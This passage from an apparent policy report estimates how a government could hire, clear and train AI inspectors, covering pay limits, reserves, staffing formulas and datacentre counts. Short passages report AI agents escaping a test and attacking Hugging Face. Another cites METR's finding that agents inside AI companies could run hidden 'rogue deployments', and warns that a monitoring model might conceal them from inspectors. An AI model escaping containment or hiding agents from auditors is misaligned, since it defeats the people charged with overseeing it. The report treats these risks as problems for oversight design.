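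A rich country could afford to keep hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries, though the Institute for Law & AI argues that this would be prohibitively expensive. At $500,000 each, 300 specialists would cost about $195 million a year. That is about 20 times CAISSI's budget, but less than the $301 million the administration wants for export enforcement in 2027. The institute also makes a much stronger objection, that existing pay ceilings probably make such salaries impossible.

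The ceilings also have political support. An engineer on $500,000 would earn more than the president, who earns $400,000, and over four times as much as a lawyer on the same mixed team. Ministers may find it easier to defend that salary for 15 named posts than for a whole agency.

### Hiring routes in the United States

The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) controls several exceptions to ordinary hiring rules. The surge report and Mahmood's paper describe the main ones.

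| Route | Legal basis | Speed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special pay | OPM approval or a law for one agency | No faster than ordinary hiring | $250,600, unless OPM approves more for a critical post |
| Direct hire | OPM authority for technical AI posts until 2028 | Skips the ranking of candidates | Ordinary pay |
| Tour of duty | Schedule A, a list of exemptions from competitive hiring | Weeks or months | Up to four years for fellowships and exchanges |
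| Secondment from a company | Law on experts and consultants (5 U.S.C. 3109) | Possibly fast, but needs internal review | Basic pay of about $163,000, or none |
| Loan from a university or non-profit | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Two years, extendable to four |
| Reserve | Status of special government employee | Days, if members already have clearance | 130 days a year |

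Special pay directly addresses the salary gap. Agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, but total pay can't exceed $250,600 unless OPM lifts that limit for a post it considers critical. Mahmood proposes letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay and hiring rules, as the Pentagon already can for some experts. Twenty would cover the frontier engineers in the mixed team. Bank regulators have a broader power to set their own pay.

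Direct hire speeds up choosing between candidates but doesn't attract them. Agencies already use it for many technical AI posts but still have trouble recruiting.

The Tech Force offers tours of duty on a large scale. OPM recruits centrally, so agencies don't have to run separate campaigns, and private-sector managers lead the fellows. Agencies pay the salaries, but Mahmood suggests that Congress provide $50 million to cover a third of the total, which implies average pay of about $150,000. The programme will also test interviews run by AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US government to use AI virtual agents as part of interviewing, hiring*. These might speed up initial screening, but an agency would still need an experienced engineer to find out whether a candidate can judge a training log.

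Staff on loan from AI companies would give an inspectorate the most current expertise. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the usual law for lending staff to the US government, excludes for-profit companies. Agencies can instead appoint company employees as experts or consultants. Those who waive government pay can keep their company salary, so they may cost the agency almost nothing.

But consultants may not do the work of an agency's regular employees, fill staff shortages or supervise officials. They could help write the first inspection procedure or advise on an unusual case, but could not carry out routine inspections once the agency had its own inspectors. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for company staff, which Mahmood proposes extending to AI posts in other agencies.

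Universities and non-profits can lend people under the Personnel Act and may share the cost or pay all of it. METR and Redwood Research would probably qualify. The lender must have employed the person for at least 90 days. An agency must certify a new lender before its first loan, but other agencies may then rely on that certification. Either side can end the arrangement at any time. One academic said that universities are often reluctant to grant leave even with plenty of notice.

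Agencies can also appoint university teachers directly under Schedule A for up to 130 working days a year, without an agreement with the university. That would suit an academic who wanted to help with inspections over the summer. Doctoral students are another possibility, since they seldom hold company shares, but few have worked at the scale of a frontier developer.

An agency can also get outside help by signing contracts before it knows exactly what it will need. Experts estimated that the agency could then order work within weeks, or two months at most, whereas choosing a contractor from scratch can take up to two years. Contractors may gather evidence and give advice, but officials have to make the decisions.

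### A reserve for emergencies

The surge report's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. Members would keep their ordinary jobs, get security clearance in advance and train together, perhaps twice a year. In a crisis the government could call them up within days. Congress could protect their jobs as it does those of military reservists, and their employers could top up their government pay.

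The report describes seven possible crises, including an AI agent that breaks out of a test and spreads through other networks. Something similar happened eight months later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A reserve could have given the government its own investigators, although without a law giving them access they would have needed OpenAI's consent, as METR did.

A reserve would be least reliable in an emergency, when an affected AI company would want its best security engineers at work. The report warns that employers may refuse to release people they had promised. Several agencies might also want the same specialists at once. The UN's roster of Iraq inspectors had three or four trained people for every inspector in the field, and an AI reserve would need at least that ratio if one crisis affected several of its members' employers.

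Mahmood proposes a smaller version, a part-time Tech Force Reserve, with $100 million for a pilot at the Pentagon. Neither proposal would provide routine inspections, since a reservist who served the full 130 days would work about half a year, and most would serve far less.

### Clearance and citizenship

Recruits who need access to secret information face a further delay. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. A recruit on a two-year tour could therefore spend half of it waiting. Investigators have to interview the applicant's family, friends, neighbours and employers.

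Temporary clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict holders so heavily that they can do little useful work. Staff who already have clearance may wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency a little over $5,000, so clearing all 100 people in the example would cost about $500,000. The delay costs far more. Agencies could avoid much of it by starting checks as soon as they identify a likely recruit or reservist, although the number of investigators limits how much this would help.

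Only citizens can get full clearance, although agencies can grant some foreigners limited access. Agencies also often reject people who have used illegal drugs in the previous year, including marijuana in states that allow it. The report recommends more consistent rules and more exceptions for AI specialists. This recommendation is reasonable for past use, since many of these specialists already protect valuable secrets at their companies, but exceptions for them alone would be hard to justify to other applicants.

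An inspectorate could avoid this problem by not requiring security clearance for many posts. Inspectors don't usually need state secrets to read a developer's training logs, which are trade secrets that an agency can protect with confidentiality rules and penalties. Clearance would be necessary for people who use intelligence about hidden datacentres or test whether models can help with weapons. Keeping those posts separate would let the inspectorate hire foreign engineers for the rest, as far as employment law allowed.

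### Conflicts of interest

American criminal law bars officials from working on a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a spouse or outside employer. Company shares can create a conflict even before the employee has the right to sell them. An engineer on leave from OpenAI therefore couldn't inspect OpenAI, and might also be unable to inspect Anthropic, because an order restricting one developer can benefit its competitors.

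Selling the shares would remove the most obvious conflict, but few people would do so for a few weeks of government work. The reserve would hire people as special government employees, a status that relaxes some rules and lets them keep their company salary but doesn't lift the ban on working on matters that affect their finances. An agency can grant waivers or keep someone off certain cases, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so there may be few cases left for that person to work on.

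Conflicts of interest are less serious when the government and the companies want the same outcome, as they might after a foreign attack on the power grid. A reserve of company engineers makes sense in those cases. But to decide whether a developer broke the law, an inspectorate would do better to use its own staff, academics without AI shares, or former company engineers who have sold their shares.

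After leaving government, officials may never represent anyone before it on a specific case in which they played a substantial part. MIT's lawyers interpret this rule cautiously and say that staff who work on a matter in government cannot work on it again when they return to MIT.

Conflict-of-interest rules for individual officials mostly don't apply to contractors, though contractors' companies may not use the work to gain an unfair advantage in later contracts. Hiring through contracts is therefore an easy way around the rules, but it weakens enforcement because an engineer whose shares would bar them from a case as an official could still advise on it as a contractor. An AI inspection law could apply the same disclosure and shareholding rules to everyone who sees a developer's records, whoever employs them.

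## How many inspectors would be needed, and how many years that takes

Pay, clearance and conflict-of-interest rules limit whom an inspectorate can hire. The number of inspectors it needs depends on how many companies and buildings it has to cover, and the time it takes to reach that number depends mostly on how many recruits join each year and how long they stay. Several of the inputs below are guesses, so the totals are rough, but they show which guesses matter.

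### How fast existing bodies grew

| Body | Starting point | Time to first inspection | Time to full staff | Lead time per person | Where the experts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) | Presidential order, no staff | 24 weeks | 2 months to pick about 200 | Under 5 months | Missile units, attachés, military linguists |
| UNMOVIC | Records and some staff of UNSCOM | Nearly 3 years from its creation, 19 days from the new resolution | About 2 years to a roster of 200 | A first course of about a month | Governments, laboratories, companies |
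| OPCW | Treaty and a preparatory commission | About 5 months from the start of the first course | About 17 months to train some 200 | About 13 months | Chemical industry, armed forces |
| NRC resident inspectors | Trial with regional inspectors | About a year from the decision | 4 years to cover every plant | About 2.5 years today | Mostly its own staff |
| IAEA | 8 safeguards staff in 1957 | No comparable figure | 22 years to 282 safeguards staff | 18–28 months | Nuclear industry and regulators |
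| OCC bank examiners | Long-established agency | Not applicable | Not applicable | 5 years or more to a commission | Trains its own recruits |
| BIS officers abroad | 12 officers in 2025 | Already inspecting | About a year to reach 25, with 65 wanted | Not published | Probably its own agents |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Temporary taskforce | No inspections | 3 years to over 100 technical staff | Not published | AI companies, universities, government |
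| EU AI Office | New law and new office | No inspection yet | 37 in its AI Safety unit after 2 years, with 160 proposed | 6–17 months to the first day at work | Officials, universities, companies |

The bodies that staffed up fastest mostly moved people who already knew the subject and worked for a government. OSIA recruited from units that the missile treaty was closing, and the NRC transferred inspectors from its regional offices. The OPCW advertised openly, but it asked for years of work in chemical plants or with munitions. More than 1,500 people applied for its second class.

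The OPCW and UNMOVIC also look faster than they were, because both had years to prepare.

Bodies that had to compete for AI specialists grew much more slowly. AISI's technical staff and the EU AI Office as a whole each grew by about three people a month, while the OPCW trained about 12 a month over its first two classes. An AI inspectorate could probably borrow customs officers, investigators and datacentre technicians at about OSIA's speed, but AISI's three a month is a more realistic rate for hiring machine-learning engineers.

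### Developers and datacentres to cover

The number of frontier developers depends on how a law defines them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five companies that have published fuller safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such published policies. American state laws are narrower, and according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), probably only a few companies currently meet their revenue and compute thresholds.

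Counting models gives larger numbers. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU's compute threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) assessed 39 of the training-data summaries that the EU requires for general-purpose models and found another 20 missing. That makes about 59 models, most of them presumably far from the frontier. Covering them all would take more desk staff than the estimate below allows.

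The best public count of AI datacentres comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates their size from satellite images and permits. It lists 99 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. The five largest account for 28% of that, and the other 94 average about 120 megawatts each. Most of the sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas.

The list is incomplete. Epoch generally includes sites that will draw at least 100 megawatts when finished, and says smaller ones are harder to find. In September 2026, the 86 sites on the list held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the remaining compute were in sites of the same average size, there would be about 195 sites worldwide. The true number is probably higher because the missing sites are mostly smaller, but a law could exempt the smallest from inspection.

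Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the AI laboratories of Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. Inspectors who visited only the developers' own machines would miss more than half of the chips, and a hidden training run could be on any of those.

### A low and a high estimate

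The low version assumes light supervision of the five developers and two short visits a year to each of Epoch's 99 sites. The high version covers twelve developers and 200 sites, with quarterly visits, one of them a longer stocktaking.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 5 | 12 |
| Inspectors per developer | 4 | 10 |
| **Inspectors for developers** | **20** | **120** |
| Datacentres | 99 | 200 |
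| Visits to each per year | 2 short | 3 short, 1 long |
| Inspector-days per site per year | 9 | 33.5 |
| Inspector-days in the field per year | 891 | 6,700 |
| **Inspectors for datacentres** | **18** | **134** |
| **Total** | **38** | **254** |

Four inspectors per developer is roughly what the EU's AI Safety unit would have if it oversaw ten companies. Ten inspectors per developer is a guess at a team that could follow training runs, testing and internal use of models at the same time. A short datacentre visit takes 4.5 inspector-days, the IAEA's average, and a long one takes 20, based on four people checking 300 servers in five days. Each datacentre inspector spends 50 days a year in the field, a figure also drawn from the IAEA. According to Nuclear Engineering International, IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023.

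The IAEA has one inspector for every four to five sites. At that ratio, 99 datacentres would need about 21 inspectors and 200 would need about 43. The low version is close to the IAEA's practice, and the high version has three times as many inspectors per site. The high version's 800 visits a year are still well below the more than 3,000 the IAEA made in 2024.

A second check starts from the chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for how many chips inspectors must examine each year:

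chips examined = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of chips in the world, M is the number a violator would need, p is the desired chance of catching them, and F is how many times a year inspectors repeat the sample. Epoch estimates that the compute deployed at the end of 2025 equalled about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, assuming chips take two quarters to go into use. Suppose a violator needs 10,000 of these for three months, so inspectors must sample four times a year, and a 90% chance of detection is enough. Inspectors would then have to examine about 11,000 chips a year. If a team of four can examine 60 a day, that takes about 740 inspector-days, or 15 inspectors.

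That is close to the 18 in the low version, which rests on very different assumptions. Both figures cover only chips at declared sites. Baker's own calculation assumed up to 2.5 billion chips, far more than exist, and gave 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year. He still judged the burden to be at most ten times the IAEA's, relative to the size of the world economy.

The inspectors would also need supporting staff. The IAEA has said that its safeguards department has around 870 people, of whom about 275 are inspectors. At the same ratio, the low version would need about 120 staff in total and the high version about 800.

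Neither version includes chip factories, where *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspections and possibly continuous monitoring. Including them could change the result more than anything else here. Watching ten chip factories around the clock, as inspectors watched the Votkinsk missile plant, would take up to 300 people, more than the high version's total. Cameras and purchase records would be much cheaper, if states accepted them as good enough.

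The number of sites is also growing quickly. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for datacentres of more than 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026. If companies built a third of them and kept proposing at that rate, the list would grow by 56 sites a year. Inspecting the new sites would require adding 10 inspectors a year in the low version and about 38 in the high one.

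### How fast trained staff accumulate

A short formula gives the number of trained inspectors over time. Let h be the number of people hired each year, r the share who qualify, a the share of trained staff who leave each year, and L the lead time in years. From time L onwards, h × r newly qualified people arrive each year, and a × N of the N already there leave. The number of trained staff t years after the first advertisement is then

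N(t) = (h r / a)(1 − e^(−a(t−L))) for t greater than L

and zero before that. It climbs steadily at first, then flattens as departures catch up with arrivals, and it never exceeds h r / a.

The first four rows of the table use illustrative inputs. The others take what they can from the cases and assume the rest.

| Inputs | h | r | a | L | Ceiling | Years to 200 trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
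| Starting example | 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 270 | 8.2 |
| Twice the hiring | 120 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 540 | 3.8 |
| Half the attrition | 60 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 540 | 6.1 |
| Lead time cut to a year | 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 270 | 7.7 |
| NRC's lead time and attrition | 60 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 2.5 | 500 | 7.2 |
| OPCW's first two classes | 113 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.1 | 694 | 3.5 |
| Staff who stay two years, as some at AISI have | 60 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 108 | Never |

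Shortening the lead time by six months brings the target forward by only six months. Halving attrition saves about two years, and doubling hiring saves more than four. A government that wants inspectors sooner should therefore focus less on shortening the course than on hiring more people and keeping them, which depends partly on pay.

The last row shows how short tours of duty limit the size of an inspectorate. If it hires 60 people a year and loses half its trained staff annually, it will never have more than 108 trained staff.

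The NRC's attrition rate is its forecast for the whole agency, so resident inspectors may leave faster or slower. The OPCW row uses the average size of the organisation's two founding classes and the share of the first class who were eventually appointed (126 of 146 trainees). It assumes that one in seven inspectors leaves each year, because service is limited to seven years.

The OPCW actually had around 200 trained inspectors about 17 months after its first course began, assuming nearly all of the second class qualified. The formula gives 3.5 years because it spreads recruits evenly, whereas the OPCW put 146 people into its first class. A large first class is the quickest way to build an inspectorate if there are enough applicants and instructors.

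The two demand estimates are 38 and 254 inspectors. The starting example produces 38 after 2.3 years but takes almost 16 years to reach 254, because 254 is close to the maximum for that example. With 120 hires a year, it takes 4.7 years to reach 254. These times assume that demand stays constant. If the number of datacentres in the high estimate grew by 56 a year, about two-thirds of the people who qualified each year would be needed just to meet the added demand.

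The same calculation works for the EU's AI Safety unit if we add the 37 people already there and assume they leave at the same rate. Suppose the Commission repeated its 2026 call for 40 people every year and gave every post to the unit, the unit lost 10% of its staff annually, and recruits needed two years from the job notice to work independently. By the end of 2030 the unit would have about 100 trained people. Including trainees, it might have 140, still short of the 160 its supporters want.

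### Too few people to teach

The formula assumes that somebody is available to train every recruit, which is unlikely in the first years. If each trained inspector can supervise one newcomer a year, an inspectorate that starts with 10 experienced people can take on 10 recruits. If nine qualify and two of the original 10 leave, it has 17 inspectors at the end of the year. At the same rates, the next five years end with 29, 49, 84, 142 and 241 inspectors, so the inspectorate passes 200 in its sixth year however much money it has.

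Starting with 30 experienced people brings that forward to the fourth year. So does keeping the original 10 and having each supervise two recruits, though the recruits would probably learn less. The first few dozen people matter far more than their share of the final staff suggests. Since engineers are scarce, borrowing these first ones to teach for two or three years may be more useful than sending them on inspections.

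Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. He recommends building a limited system for AI early, with powers that governments can extend quickly. A small inspectorate with modest powers would also produce the supervisors a larger one will need.

### Skills that go out of date

An inspector's knowledge of the law and of how to question witnesses and count machines lasts for years. So does much of the knowledge used in what Baker and colleagues call personnel-based methods, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes, which they think need relatively little preparation.

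The ability to judge a training log goes out of date quickly because the hardware keeps changing. The sites in Epoch's data contain three models of Nvidia chip, two versions of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips, so an engineer trained only on Nvidia hardware would need retraining before visiting one of Amazon's largest sites. A Chinese datacentre that Epoch has studied runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, which few Western engineers are likely to have used.

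Site records go out of date too. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's datacentre in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch's current page gives 1,246. Part of the increase may be a correction, since Epoch says about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But if the owner added 300 megawatts of equipment in a few weeks, an inspector's chip count from October would already be out of date.

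Refresher training reduces how much work a staff can do. If technical inspectors spent two weeks of every quarter on new methods, 200 of them would do the work of about 169. Skipping the training would keep all 200 at work, but some would judge logs by the standards of machines that developers no longer use. Attrition figures do not include inspectors who fall behind but stay, so an inspectorate would have to retest its technical staff to find them.

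Engineers who move back and forth between the inspectorate and industry would keep such skills current, though each move costs the inspectorate trained staff.

### AI tools in place of staff

Software could reduce the number of inspectors needed. In January 2026 the IAEA, which describes a growing workload and strained budgets, listed an initiative to find uses for AI in its safeguards work and make that work more efficient. It also wants outside help to improve its staff's understanding of AI. These plans do not include an estimate of how many hours AI might save.

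If the working year has 220 days, an IAEA inspector who spends 50 of them in the field spends more than three days on preparation, reports and analysis for every day on site. If AI tools halved this desk work, an inspector could manage about 81 field days a year, and the high version would need 82 datacentre inspectors instead of 134. Inspectors would still have to travel to the sites, though, and a few would dislike spending that much of the year away from home.

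The saving could be bigger for audits, which consist mostly of reading. The best evidence from 2026 is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which took at most 37 days. Paying people at the rate of AISI's most senior researchers to read every message and file once would have cost roughly $260,000, while METR used $400,000 of computing credits. The credits presumably paid for much more than one reading. AI clearly sped up the work, but it isn't obvious that it made the work cheaper.

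Automated monitoring of equipment is less mature. Kimpson's power monitor needs a competent person to set it up, and repeating the setup after every major change to a datacentre could take up much of the time the monitor saves.

The most serious objection is that the best tools come from the companies under inspection, as METR's did. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. An inspectorate that relied on such a model to search the logs for rogue agents would also run the risk that the model hid them.

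An inspectorate could still use AI tools. Besides using an open-weight model, it could have models from two competing developers read the same records. It could also test a tool by planting known violations in ordinary logs. If the tool found all 60 planted cases, the inspectorate could be about 95% confident that it missed fewer than 5% of cases like those. The test would reveal little about how well the tool finds violations that nobody thought of planting, so experienced engineers would still have to invent new violations to plant and read a sample of the logs themselves. AI would then mostly replace junior staff who read documents, and an inspectorate also trains its future senior engineers in those posts.

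### Set against the forecasts

If a government advertised its first posts in January 2027, its first inspectors would qualify in July 2028, after a lead time of 18 months. In the starting example, it would have 200 trained staff by the spring of 2035. If it hired at twice that rate, it would reach 200 by the autumn of 2030.

AI developers are building much faster. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Epoch's projections run to 2028, about when the first class of inspectors would qualify. Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be complete in the second quarter of 2028, with nearly twice the power of today's largest site. It also expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about two and a half times Colossus 2's current capacity.

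Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated in late 2025 that, if current trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A 90-day run on that many chips at 40% of peak speed would use about 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost 800 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Inspectors who had practised on a public supercomputer would be auditing something far larger.

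These hardware forecasts could prove too high. Developers may not find enough power or money, and local opposition may stop some sites. A government that had hired inspectors to match the forecasts would then have too many for a while.

Hiring for the low version is much less risky. At the average cost per head of the mixed team of 100 described earlier, 38 inspectors would cost about $10 million a year, the same as the American AI centre's present budget. With 60 hires a year from January 2027, they would finish training by about April 2029. If building had continued as Epoch expects, they would then be available to supervise everyone hired after them.
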